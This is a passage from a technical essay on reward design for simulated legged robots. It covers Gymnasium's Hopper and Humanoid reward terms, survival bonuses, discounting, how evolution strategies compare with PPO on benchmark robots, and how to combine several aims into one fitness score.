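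Some of the successful robots walked stiff-legged, since straight legs give a long stride. Reil and Husbands proposed also selecting for low energy use, measured by average motor activity, and expected this to make the robots bend their knees. This would have added a penalty on effort to a fitness function that already rewarded distance, encouraged rhythmic movement and ended the trial at a fall.

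### Hopper and Humanoid, term by term

Deep reinforcement learning researchers have mostly tested walking on a small set of simulated robots in Gymnasium, an open library of test tasks. They run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, dates the first version to 2016 and estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used these robots. Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top, confined to a vertical plane, with three motors. Humanoid has two legs, two arms and 17 motors. Farama Foundation's *Hopper* and Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, the two documentation pages, give these default settings:

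| | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Forward velocity (m/s) | multiplied by 1 | multiplied by 1.25 |
| Survival bonus per step | 1 | 5 |
| Control cost | 0.001 × sum of squared actions | 0.1 × sum of squared actions |
| Contact cost | none | 0.0000005 × sum of squared contact forces, capped at 10 |
| "Unhealthy", which ends the episode | torso at 0.7 m or lower, or tilted by 0.2 radians (11 degrees) or more | torso below 1 m or above 2 m |
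| Length of a step | 0.008 s | 0.015 s |
| Longest episode | 1,000 steps (8 s) | 1,000 steps (15 s) |

The reward for a step is the sum of the first two rows minus the costs. Hopper also becomes unhealthy if almost any other reading leaves the range from −100 to 100, presumably to catch a simulation that has gone wrong.

The weights are hard to interpret without knowing how large each term can get. Each of Hopper's three actions lies between −1 and 1, so its control cost is at most 0.003 per step, compared with a survival bonus of 1. A cost that small can do little more than decide between gaits that are otherwise equally good. Humanoid's actions lie between −0.4 and 0.4, which caps its control cost at 0.27 per step, equal to the reward for moving at about 0.2 metres per second.

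Humanoid's survival bonus far outweighs its other reward terms. A robot that stands for the full 15 seconds collects 5,000, and walking at 1 metre per second adds only 1,250. It would have to run at 4 metres per second for the forward term to equal the bonus. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016), an earlier test suite with similar robots, gave its humanoid a bonus of only 0.2 per step and velocity a weight of 1, so surviving a step earned as much as moving at 0.2 metres per second. In that suite, Hopper's bonus was already 1, and the two-legged planar Walker had none.

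Version 5 of the Gymnasium environments corrected two of these terms. Earlier versions gave the survival bonus on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. Under the default settings an episode ends at the first unhealthy step, so a humanoid collected 5 points for the step on which it fell. Those points are a twentieth of the total bonus for a robot that falls after 20 steps, but a negligible share for one that lasts 1,000. The Farama Foundation reports faster learning since the change. Version 5 also fixed a bug that had kept Humanoid's contact cost at zero throughout version 4, even though the documentation listed it as part of the reward.

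Version 5 also reports each term separately after every step, which would have made the missing cost easier to notice. It kept the old default robots, which date from about 2012 and are unrealistic according to the Farama Foundation itself. Researchers still use these kinds of robots. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) trains a Hopper, a Walker, an Ant and a Humanoid from camera images, rewarding them for moving forwards while upright and ending the episode if they fall.

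### Velocity adds up to distance

The forward term at step $t$ is the change in position divided by the length of the step. Over an episode of $T$ steps, every position between the first and the last cancels, just as potentials do in a shaping reward:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{\Delta t} = \frac{x_T - x_0}{\Delta t}$$

A Hopper that ends 16 metres ahead after 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds therefore collects 16/0.008 = 2,000 from this term, whether it hopped steadily or stopped halfway. If it falls early, $x_T$ is its position when it fell. The term is the biped's 2002 fitness measure in different units, except that it rewards progress in only one direction. A robot that walked backwards away from the start would have scored well on the 2002 measure but would get a negative score here.

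The identity also makes benchmark scores easier to read. Gymnasium lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for Hopper. A robot that survives the whole episode gets 1,000 of that from the bonus, so it needs at least 2,800 from moving, which means travelling 22.4 metres in 8 seconds.

Discounting breaks the identity, because a metre covered later then counts for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight on a reward halves about every 69 steps, or 0.55 seconds of Hopper's time. Suppose that one Hopper moves steadily at 1 metre per second for the whole episode, and another throws itself forwards at 3 metres per second and falls after 60 steps. Ignoring the control cost, they compare as follows:

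| | Steady hopping | Lunge and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 8 m | 1.44 m |
| Velocity reward, undiscounted | 1,000 | 180 |
| Velocity reward, discounted | 100 | 136 |
| Velocity reward and survival bonus, discounted | 200 | 181 |

On distance the steady robot wins easily. On discounted velocity the lunge wins, and the survival bonus reverses the order again. So for a learner that discounts, the bonus can do a job that plain distance does by itself, which is to make staying up worth more than a quick dive. (A policy-gradient learner estimates discounted returns from every state it visits and not only from the start, so the table simplifies its objective. But each of its decisions still looks only a second or so ahead.)

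*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* describes a case that looks similar. Its experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 for training but measured performance by undiscounted return. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, tended to produce robots that jumped forwards and fell over. On Walker, the robot with no survival bonus, REINFORCE averaged 507 over training, while a method that limited the size of each policy change averaged 1,383 on the same reward, so the reward and the discount factor can't be the whole explanation. The paper attributes the falls to REINFORCE converging too early on a poor solution. It also lists diving forwards as a poor solution that training can get stuck in on Hopper, which does have the bonus.

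### Where the added terms came from

The Farama Foundation credits neither robot to evolutionary robotics. It traces both to work on optimal control by three researchers, Tom Erez, Yuval Tassa and Emanuel Todorov, who also built MuJoCo. They used model-predictive control, in which a computer simulates the robot a short way into the future, finds the best sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. The designer states the task as a cost to minimise. For their hopping robot, Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Periodic Tasks with Contacts*, used

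$$\ell = 10(v-1)^2 + 0.1(h-1)^2 + 0.01\|u\|^2$$

where $v$ is horizontal velocity in metres per second, $h$ is the height of the centre of mass in metres and $u$ is the control signal. The effort penalty in the benchmark has the same form as the last term here. The rest is different. This hopper had to hold a speed of 1 metre per second, and going faster cost it as much as going slower. It received no bonus for surviving.

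The humanoid task differs even more from its source. In *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization*, Tassa, Erez and Todorov (2012) wanted a simulated humanoid to get up from the floor and stay standing. Their cost function penalised a centre of mass that was not above the feet, a torso that was not above the centre of mass, a torso too high or too low, and any horizontal velocity. The benchmark's goal is to run forwards as fast as possible, which would have scored very badly under that cost function. The benchmark kept the robot, the simulator, the penalty on effort and the practice of adding up weighted terms.

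The forward term and the bonus appear in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a forerunner of PPO. The hopper's reward was forward velocity minus a small multiple of squared effort, plus 1 for every time step before a fall. Today's formula is the same except for the effort weight. The episode ended when the torso's height or angle passed a threshold. The two-legged walker's reward also had a penalty on hard foot impacts, to make it walk smoothly instead of hopping.

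The paper does not explain where the survival bonus came from. One likely source is cart-pole balancing, a much older reinforcement-learning task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, and which the same paper used as a baseline. In the 2016 test suite, the cart-pole task gives a reward of 10 per step, minus small penalties for tilt and effort, and ends when the pole leans more than 0.2 radians. Gymnasium's Hopper has the same limit on its torso. The connection is inferred from this resemblance, and none of these papers confirms it. If the inference is right, reinforcement-learning researchers took the bonus and the ending rule from a task where staying upright is the entire goal and added them to one where the goal is to travel.

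However, a hopper can collect the full bonus by learning to stand still. The learning curves in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* mark the score for balancing without moving forward. The natural policy gradient, one of the older methods in the comparison, never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. The next section covers how the bonus affects evolution.

Control researchers had also found that planning only a short way ahead can cause failures. In work by Erez, Tassa and Todorov, a hopper that plans over too short a period pulls up its leg near the end of each plan, because landing would slow it down and raising the leg keeps it in the air a few steps longer. As the planning window moves forward, the controller has to land the robot from a contorted position, and it fails. Erez and colleagues fixed this by computing a complete hopping cycle in advance and using it to estimate the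 cost of everything beyond the end of the plan. A learned value function serves a similar purpose in policy-gradient learning. Evolution with a full-length trial avoids the problem because the score already includes the landing.

*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) examined how much such design choices matter by comparing Gymnasium's Hopper with the version in the DeepMind Control Suite, another widely used collection of tasks. In the DeepMind version, the reward always lies between 0 and 1, the robot has one more joint, and a fallen robot earns nothing while the episode continues to its full 1,000 steps. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm, solved the Gymnasium version but struggled with the DeepMind one. Two algorithms that learn a model of the robot did at least as well as soft actor-critic on the Gymnasium version but earned no reward on the DeepMind one.

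The ending rule alone did not explain the gap. When Voelcker and colleagues removed it from the Gymnasium version, only one of the three algorithms got worse. The rule also affected a fourth algorithm, which receives no task reward and learns to produce behaviours that are easy to tell apart. With early endings, that algorithm learned a variety of hops and other movements. In the version without them, it learned to fold the robot into different shapes and lie still.

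### Rewards for robots that follow commands

Researchers who train policies for real legged robots have largely given up on rewarding distance. An operator wants to steer the robot, so the policy receives a commanded velocity and the reward measures how closely the robot follows it. *FT-WBC* (2026), on legged robots that also handle objects, uses

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\|c - v\|^2}{0.25^2}\right)$$

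where $c$ is the commanded horizontal velocity and $v$ the actual one, both in metres per second. This is closer to the cost from 2011 than to the benchmark reward, since exceeding the command is as bad as falling short of it. Its sum over an episode is no longer a distance in any units.

When the robot is far from its target speed, the exponential barely rewards improvement, unlike a squared error. With the 2011 cost, a robot commanded to move at 1 metre per second reduces its cost from 10 to 2.5 by speeding up from 0 to 0.5. With the exponential, the same improvement raises the reward from practically zero to 0.02, out of a maximum of 1. Most of the reward lies within about 0.25 metres per second of the commanded speed, and at that error the reward is 0.37. The bounded scale prevents one large error from outweighing every other term, but it gives an untrained robot very little guidance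 unless some of the commands are close to what it already does.

Tassa and colleagues replaced squared errors with a function that is smooth near the target and linear further away. This keeps each term proportional to a physical distance, which in their experience made the weights easier to choose.

Rewarding a robot for matching a velocity still doesn't specify how it should move its legs, so designers correct faults in the resulting motion one at a time. The table combines terms from *FT-WBC* with the humanoid gait terms in *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), which trains robots to imitate recorded movements.

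| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Fault it corrects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar velocity | Reward for matching the command, weight 1 | Standing still, or moving at the wrong speed | *FT-WBC* |
| Turning rate | Reward for matching the command, weight 0.5 | Drifting off course | *FT-WBC* |
| Roll and pitch rates | Penalty on their squares, weight 0.001 | A rocking body | *FT-WBC* |
| Foot air time | Reward for the time a foot spends swinging, while it stays below 0.5 m | Shuffling | *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* |
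| Foot sliding | Penalty for sideways or forward motion of a foot on the ground | Skating | *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* |
| Distance between the feet | Penalty for standing too wide | A straddling walk | *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* |
| Foot orientation | Penalty for tilted soles | Walking on the edges of the feet | *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* |
| Torque, joint acceleration, change of action | Penalties on each | Forceful or jerky movement | *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* |

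*FT-WBC* also has terms for lifting the swinging foot clear of the ground, making soft contacts, and avoiding collisions and slips. In the classification by Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, most of these are behavioural terms, whereas the benchmark's forward velocity was close to an aggregate measure, so the designer now specifies more of the solution.

Some terms need their own correction. Rewarding air time encourages the robot to hold a leg up, and the 0.5-metre ceiling in the table probably exists to limit that. Even the humanoids trained to imitate recorded movement needed such terms, because a policy can follow a recording closely and still slide its feet.

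The weights can't be compared directly, because the terms have different units. *FT-WBC*'s penalty subtracts 0.001 per step when the body rocks at 1 radian per second and 0.1 at 10 radians per second, because it squares the angular velocity. The weights also don't transfer from one robot to another. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) trains seven legged robots, from small quadrupeds to humanoids, and chooses both the active terms and their weights for each task.

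The length of a time step can also affect the total reward. *UniLab* (2026), a training system for simulated robots, multiplies the whole weighted sum by the time between actions, so the total for the same behaviour stays roughly the same if a designer doubles the number of actions per second. With that factor, a plain forward-velocity term would add up to metres travelled. Gymnasium doesn't apply the factor, so Hopper's forward-velocity term would total 4,000 for the same 16 metres if its time steps lasted 0.004 seconds.

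With this many terms, some will be wrong without anyone noticing, as Humanoid's contact cost was. The *Changelog* for mjlab, a robot-learning library released in January 2026, records fixes for two such errors. The library had measured foot height from a fixed zero level instead of from the ground below, so a foot resting on a high stair would have counted as raised. It had also miscalculated electrical power for any motor whose gear ratio was not 1. Both errors change which walk scores best, but neither stops a robot from learning to walk.

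Fast simulators make it practical to tune all this by hand. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), another library of simulated robots, reports about 92,000 steps per second when PPO trains a walking humanoid on a single graphics processor. At that speed, a typical training run in the paper, 60 million steps, takes about 11 minutes. A designer who sees the robot shuffle can add a term and have a new gait soon afterwards. The Farama Foundation recommends a similar routine to people who load a new robot into its environments, which is to start with a control cost of zero and raise it as needed. Reil and Husbands worked the same way when they saw their networks become inactive and added a term for rhythm.

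### Taking terms out again

Some recent work moves back towards scoring the result. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) trains one policy with 12 joint commands to cross many kinds of terrain, and uses the same reward on all of them:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{succ}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{fail}} + \text{five per-step terms}$$

The first two terms record success or failure when the episode ends and supply most of the reward. The per-step terms cover motion, posture, contacts and facing forwards. The policy receives a goal to reach instead of a speed to match, so nobody has to decide in advance how fast a robot should cross a gap or climb a step.

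Such a reward makes the search harder. At a discount factor of 0.99, a success 500 steps away is discounted to less than 1 per cent of its full value, and a policy that never succeeds learns only from failures and from the small terms. *A Balanced Data Diet* is about the difficulty of exploration in very large training runs. A designer who removes hints from the reward has to guide the policy in some other way, for instance by starting it on easy terrain.

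This robot still needs five per-step reward terms, and a humanoid may well need more because it falls more easily. The simulated MIT Humanoid described earlier learned to run without its three hints, though less well, and its reward still included several penalties.

The sparser benchmark rewards had similar effects. A forward-velocity term measures where the body goes but not which way it faces, so the sideways and backwards gaits that Salimans and colleagues saw could score well. A term for facing forwards, like the one in *A Balanced Data Diet*, would penalise such gaits. In these cases the robots trained with fewer terms still got where they were going, but their gaits were worse and they were less reliable in difficult manoeuvres. An odd gait does no harm in a simulated benchmark, but on a real robot it can wear out the joints or tip the machine over on ground that the simulator didn't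 include.

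## The same reward given to evolution and to reinforcement learning

A survival bonus adds the same amount to every step but not to every trial, because a robot that falls early stops collecting it. Unlike a constant added to every trial's fitness, the bonus can therefore change how an evolutionary algorithm ranks the population. A motionless robot may then rank above one that has nearly learned to run but still falls.

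Suppose a robot's reward at each step is its forward speed in metres per second plus a bonus, and a trial lasts up to 1,000 steps. One robot stands still throughout. Another runs at 2 metres per second and falls at step 300, which ends its trial. With a bonus of 1, standing earns 1,000 and running earns 300 × (2 + 1) = 900. The table gives the totals for other bonuses, ignoring costs, and the number of steps the runner needs to beat standing.

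| Bonus per step | Standing for 1,000 steps | Running, then falling at step 300 | Steps of running needed to beat standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 603 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 750 | 825 | 273 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 334 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 501 |

Evolution improves a gait through small changes, and early versions usually fall soon. Without a bonus, a robot that staggers forwards and falls scores higher than one that stands. With a bonus of 1, a runner needs 334 steps to overtake standing, and a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second needs 667. Selection discards the versions that fall sooner, so standing still becomes a local optimum, although it is far from the best solution.

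### Five walkers and two rewards

In *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2020) trained five robots in the PyBullet physics simulator, separately with evolution and with reinforcement learning. For evolution, they used the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each action, so the policies were almost deterministic. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO with its default settings; PPO adjusts the amount of noise in its actions as it learns. They ran each combination of algorithm, robot and reward ten times, for 50 million steps each time.

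They started with PyBullet's standard reward, which its designers wrote for reinforcement learning:

$$r = v + b - c_1\,\overline{u\dot{q}} - c_2\,\overline{u^2} - 0.1\,n - f$$

Here $v$ is speed towards a target and $b$ is the survival bonus. The next term penalizes electricity use, calculated as the average product of each motor's action $u$ and its joint's speed $\dot{q}$, and the term after it penalizes the average squared action. $n$ is the number of joints at their limits, and $f$ is 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise. The humanoid has $b = 2$, $c_1 = 8.5$ and $c_2 = 0.425$, and the other robots have $b = 1$, $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 0.1$.

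Evolution earned more reward than PPO on four of the five robots, all but the humanoid. But when Pagliuca and his co-authors measured the distance travelled towards the target, the robots trained with PPO went much farther. In most replications on those four robots, evolution found a posture the robot could hold without moving, while the evolved humanoid moved on the spot to delay its fall. The evolved robots got their reward from the bonus and from low penalties rather than from the term for walking.

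The team then redesigned the reward for evolution, starting with speed alone and adding a term whenever they saw a fault. Speed alone was enough for Hopper and Walker2D, which cannot tip sideways. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that also moves in a vertical plane, sometimes failed to use all its joints. The four-legged Ant sometimes slid forwards and fell, or stayed still.

The PyBullet simulator pushes a joint back when it goes past its limit. The evolved humanoids exploited this by driving their joints past the limits for several steps and then reversing the motors, so that the motors' torque and the simulator's correction acted in the same direction. The combined push threw the robot towards the target in a physically unrealistic jump, after which it fell. A penalty for pushing joints over their limits stopped this.

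| Robot | Standard bonus | Redesigned bonus | Other redesigned terms, besides speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | none | none |
| Walker2D | 1 | none | none |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | none | −0.1 for each joint at its limit |
| Ant | 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 for each joint at its limit; −0.01 × average squared action |
| Humanoid | 2 | 0.75 | Ant's terms; a penalty for pushing joints over their limits; −0.1 per radian of error in heading |

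With these rewards, evolution produced robots that walked well in all replications, except for the humanoid, which walked well in most. PPO did much worse with them than with the standard rewards. On Hopper and Walker2D it never improved. On HalfCheetah and Ant it improved for a while and then got worse. PPO learned adequately with the new reward only on the humanoid.

The humanoid is also the only robot whose redesigned reward kept a large bonus. That fits the team's view that PPO needs one to get started, though one robot is weak evidence and its reward differed from the others in several ways. The redesign removed or reduced the penalties for electricity use, effort and falling as well as the bonus. Pagliuca and his co-authors thought those penalties had also helped PPO, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

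Evolution's success depended on population size as well as the reward. In a further test reported in the paper's 2019 preprint, humanoids evolved with a population of 500 averaged a reward of 1,867, while those evolved with populations of 40, 100 and 200 all averaged less than 200.

### Searches that stood still and searches that did not

Two years earlier, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) had met the same problem in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. They trained deterministic linear policies with a method close to an evolution strategy. It tries a random change to the policy's parameters and the exact opposite change, then moves towards whichever scored better. On the MuJoCo benchmark robots, the survival bonus led the search to policies that stood still for a thousand steps. The researchers therefore subtracted the bonus during training on all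 four tasks that have one (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid) and restored it when measuring final scores.

They also guessed why the bonus was there. Random actions keep a robot constantly moving, so the bonus probably helps learners whose policies are random. Pagliuca and his co-authors later proposed essentially the same explanation. Their paper cites the earlier one for its search method but not for this explanation.

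*Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* reports the same problem with three other evolution strategies, which got stuck on robots that stayed upright without moving forward. The gradient-based methods in the comparison did not get stuck. The paper followed Mania and colleagues in removing the bonus, but only for the evolution strategies.

Salimans and colleagues, whose evolution strategy was the best known on these tasks, report no such change. They ranked the scores and, for hopping and swimming, divided each action into ten discrete levels to encourage more varied behaviour. Their humanoid still scored 6,000, more than the 5,000 it could earn by standing.

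Their published figures do contain a hint that standing still slowed the search down. They recorded how many steps the evolution strategy and TRPO, the forerunner of PPO, took to reach a quarter and half of TRPO's final score. Subtracting one from the other gives the cost of the second quarter:

| Task | Score at a quarter and at half | Survival bonus | Extra steps, TRPO | Extra steps, evolution strategy |
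|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 877 to 1,718 | 1 | 0.30 million | 3.35 million |
| Walker2d | 958 to 1,916 | 1 | 0.72 million | 12.3 million |
| HalfCheetah | −1 to 794 | none | 0.80 million | 0.69 million |
| Swimmer | 42 to 71 | none | 0.78 million | 0.26 million |

The evolution strategy reached the first quarter sooner than TRPO on all four tasks. It then slowed drastically on Hopper and Walker2d, in a range of scores that includes 1,000, the score a robot earns there by standing for a whole episode. This evidence is only suggestive, because Salimans and colleagues don't discuss the slowdown or describe what the robots were doing at that stage. HalfCheetah and Swimmer may also have been easier simply because their episodes don't end in a fall.

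Pagliuca and his co-authors also ran this evolution strategy on the MuJoCo robots with the ordinary bonus. In the preprint, Hopper averaged 3,284 and Walker2D 5,087, so both robots were certainly moving. Humanoid averaged 5,661, only 661 more than standing still would earn. If it stayed up for the whole episode, those 661 points are enough for a speed of about half a metre per second.

The same algorithm learned to do more than stand on MuJoCo's Hopper and Walker2D but not on PyBullet's, although the bonus was 1 in both simulators. A likely reason is that the penalty for moving is negligible in MuJoCo's Hopper and substantial in PyBullet's. But the simulated bodies also differ, and the searches that got stuck in MuJoCo faced the same small penalties. Ranking the scores does not reliably prevent standing still either, since the three strategies in the linear-policy paper rank their candidates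 and still ended up standing in place.

### Removing the bonus from four algorithms

Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, isolated the effect of the bonus better by training robots with and without the reward for staying upright and comparing the distances travelled, with ten replications of each condition. Besides the evolution strategy and PPO, they tested soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, which both learn to estimate the value of each action and can reuse old experience. SAC trains a random policy and rewards it for staying random, while TD3 trains a deterministic policy and normally adds some noise to its actions during data collection.

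| Algorithm | Hopper and Walker2D without the bonus | Hopper and Walker2D with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | Walks | Stands still |
| PPO | Falls after a few steps | Walks |
| TD3 | Fails on Walker2D and in some Hopper runs | Does better |
| SAC | Walks in most runs | Similar average distance, with less variation between runs |

A third task, Bipedal Hardcore, put a two-legged walker on an obstacle course. All four algorithms learned to walk without the bonus, and adding it reduced the distance each one travelled.

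The results for the evolution strategy and PPO agree with those of 2020. The other two results contradict the simple rule that evolution should do without a survival bonus and reinforcement learning should have one. SAC mostly managed without the bonus on Hopper and Walker2D, and even PPO did better without it on the obstacle course. Milano and Nolfi suggest that the bonus helps when a learner cannot discover walking by itself and does harm when it can. This explanation fits the results well but gives a designer little guidance before the first training run.

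### Why PPO needs the bonus

Pagliuca and his co-authors attribute the difference to noise. A deterministic policy can stand by holding one stable posture, but a policy that adds large random torques knocks the robot over unless it learns active balance, so it must learn that to collect the bonus. Balance is then a step towards walking. Without the bonus, the noisy robot falls before it has walked far enough to learn much, whereas a deterministic one can learn to walk directly.

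In Milano and Nolfi's work on video games, the evolution strategy learned to move the player to a particular spot and leave it there in both *Centipede* and *Breakout*. PPO could not hold a position so exactly, and in *Breakout* it learned to intercept the ball from many places. The evolution strategy did better in *Centipede*, where staying put was the better strategy, and PPO did better in *Breakout*, where it was not.

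They also added random noise to the actions of the evolution strategy's walking robots. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 improved the results on Hopper and Humanoid and made no significant difference on Walker2D. Noise like PPO's, which starts with a standard deviation near 1, made the results worse on all three. Large noise evidently makes walking harder to learn, but this doesn't show that noise determines whether the bonus helps. One could test this by evolving robots with PPO's level of noise, with and without the bonus. If the explanation is right, the bonus should then help evolution.

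TD3 and SAC don't fit this account well, since TD3 has a deterministic policy but needed the bonus more. Milano and Nolfi therefore add that algorithms differ in how well they explore, and that SAC's reward for randomness helps it. This is plausible, but it explains little unless someone measures exploration separately from success at walking. Noise can't fully explain the results, since the natural policy gradient also uses random actions and never got the hopper or the walker moving despite the survival bonus.

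Discounting offers a different explanation, which neither study tested. Evolution compared plain sums, while PPO commonly discounts with $\gamma = 0.99$. Take the standing robot and the runner that falls at step 300, with a bonus of 1:

| | Standing | Running, then falling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1,000 | 900 |
| Discounted return from the start | 100 | 285 |

So for a learner that discounts, running still earns far more reward with this bonus, and noise isn't needed to explain why. Removing the bonus creates the opposite problem, as in the earlier comparison of two Hoppers, where lunging and falling earned more discounted velocity than hopping steadily. Discounting could therefore explain both of PPO's results. It can't explain SAC's, because SAC's usual discount factor is also 0.99, yet without the bonus it still mostly walked.

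Discounting certainly produced a false contrast between evolution and reinforcement learning on another task. In Swimmer, a chain of three rods has to move through a liquid, with no survival bonus. Evolutionary methods easily scored over 300, with a best of 362, while deep reinforcement learning barely reached 100. Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, traced the gap to the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at the end of a 1,000-step episode has 0.00004 times the weight of one at the start, so throwing the tail forwards and then getting stuck has a higher discounted return than swimming. The learners had found the best behaviour for this discounted objective. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, four reinforcement learning algorithms scored over 300, although two were somewhat unstable.

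*RVI-SAC* (2024) confirms that SAC needs a higher discount factor on Swimmer, 0.999 in its tests. The same setting lowered SAC's performance on the other robots, so designers cannot simply raise the factor everywhere.

Credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions caused a result, may also matter. Milano and Nolfi point out that reinforcement learning, unlike evolution, struggles with rare or late rewards. But the speed reward arrives at every step, so a shortage of feedback can't by itself explain why PPO fails without the bonus. Credit assignment more likely matters through the value function. Early in training, a robot that hardly moves expects almost no reward, so it loses almost nothing by falling. With a bonus of 1 per step, a state from which it usually survives another 30 steps is worth about 26 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and an action that causes an immediate fall gets a strongly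 negative advantage. PPO can therefore learn which actions to avoid before the robot can walk. Evolution scores only the whole trial, so it gets no such information about individual actions. This mechanism is an inference from how the algorithm works, and it would apply to TD3 and SAC too, so it doesn't explain why SAC succeeds without the bonus.

If the bonus mainly teaches a robot not to fall, PPO should need it less on a body that is hard to tip over. The results in *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization* (Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova, 2026) are consistent with that. The study compared PPO with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also learns which parameters to change together, on a low four-legged robot with eight hinges. Each run had 2 million steps, divided into 10-second trials. None of the three rewards included a survival bonus. On speed alone,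 PPO did as well as CMA-ES.

PPO did worse on their second reward, which they adapted from Gymnasium's Ant. This reward subtracts a small contact penalty and half the magnitude of the control signal from the forward velocity. Driving all eight hinges at full strength lowers the reward by about 1.4 per step, so the robot has to move at 1.4 metres per second to offset it. Most of the neural networks performed very poorly on this reward, and Godin-Dubois and his co-authors blame the penalty on large movements for making the first steps of learning hard. A reward can therefore favour staying still even without a survival bonus. Gymnasium's Ant has such a bonus, but adding it here would probably not have helped evolution, because every trial lasted 10 seconds and every candidate would have received the same total bonus.

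When a fall ends the episode, the bonus can also remove an incentive to fall early. *HuMBLE* (2026), on training humanoids from human movement, still gives a constant reward at every step, partly to keep the total reward positive. Without a bonus, if penalties outweigh the other rewards by 0.2 per step, a robot that lasts 1,000 steps scores −200 and one that falls after 20 scores −4. Both evolution and reinforcement learning would then favor falling at once. The rewards redesigned for evolution had few penalties, which is probably why they needed little or no bonus.

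### What a benchmark comparison measures

In the PyBullet experiments, which algorithm does better depends on the reward and the measure of performance. With the standard reward, evolution scores higher on four robots, but PPO clearly wins when judged by distance. With the redesigned reward, evolution wins on most robots by either measure. Pagliuca and his co-authors conclude that a comparison may be biased if its reward is tuned for one kind of algorithm, and that each kind should have its own tuned reward. Milano and Nolfi go further and call benchmarking without such tuning potentially useless.

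The 2020 team's own work shows how hard it is to tune fairly. When evolution failed, they repaired its reward term by term, but they gave PPO the standard reward unchanged, and then evolution's reward. Nobody made a similar effort to repair PPO's results, for example by raising its discount factor or adding a moderate bonus to the redesigned reward. The experiment establishes that a good reward for one of these algorithms can be a bad one for the other, but not which algorithm would perform better after equal work on both.

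That work also uses trials that published learning curves leave out. Mania and colleagues argue that a fair count of the samples an algorithm needs should include the trials used to tune its settings. The same argument applies to trials used to find a reward.

Another difficulty is that their own comparison varies both the algorithm and the training reward. All the scores include the survival bonus, but only PPO trained with it. After a million steps on Hopper, their random search had reached 3,047 and PPO about 2,300. On Walker2d, the search had reached 894 and PPO about 3,500. Removing the bonus was reasonable, since the search would otherwise have settled on standing still, but we can't tell from the results how much of the difference comes from the search method.

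Benchmark score targets can mislead in the same way. Earlier papers had counted the Humanoid task as learned at scores of 2,500 or 5,280. A humanoid that stands for 500 steps reaches the lower target, apart from a small penalty for effort, and one that stands for a whole episode comes close to the higher one. Mania and colleagues therefore set their target at 6,000.

Researchers can avoid much of this by measuring success separately from the training reward. They can train each algorithm on whatever reward suits it and then compare distance travelled, falls and energy use, provided each algorithm gets a similar tuning budget. Distance alone is not a sufficient measure for every purpose, since the humanoid's unrealistic jumps also covered ground, but it was enough to show that the highest-scoring robots in the PyBullet experiments were standing still.

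## Combining several aims: sums, products and separate objectives

A designer can measure distance, falls and energy use separately after training, but during training most search methods need a single number to maximise. Designers usually weight the measurements and add them up. Some evolutionary roboticists multiplied them instead, and others changed the selection step to handle several scores at once.

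### Multiplying speed, straightness and clearance

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved neural networks that drove a Khepera robot round a looped corridor 8 to 12 cm wide. They scored every step by

$$f = V\,\big(1-\sqrt{\Delta v}\big)\,(1-i)$$

$V$ is the average speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction. $\Delta v$ is the difference between the wheels' speeds, counting forward as positive and backward as negative. $i$ is the highest reading among the eight infrared sensors, which rises as a wall gets closer. All three range from 0 to 1. The factors reward speed, straight driving and distance from walls. Fitness is the average of $f$ over a trial of 80 steps.

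The square root makes the middle factor drop sharply even for small differences. A $\Delta v$ of 0.04 lowers it to 0.8, whereas $1-\Delta v$ would lower it only to 0.96.

Suppose a designer took an equal-weight average of the same three factors instead:

| Behaviour | $V$ | $1-\sqrt{\Delta v}$ | $1-i$ | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still, away from walls | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
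| Spinning at full speed, away from walls | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Wheels at full speed, pressed against a wall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Driving along the corridor | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

The average is the same for the robot that works and the three that don't, because high marks on two aims make up for complete failure on the third. The product also increases more when the weakest factor improves. For the driving robot, raising the speed factor by 0.1 adds 0.036 to the product, while raising either of the other two by 0.1 adds 0.048. The average goes up by 0.033 in each case.

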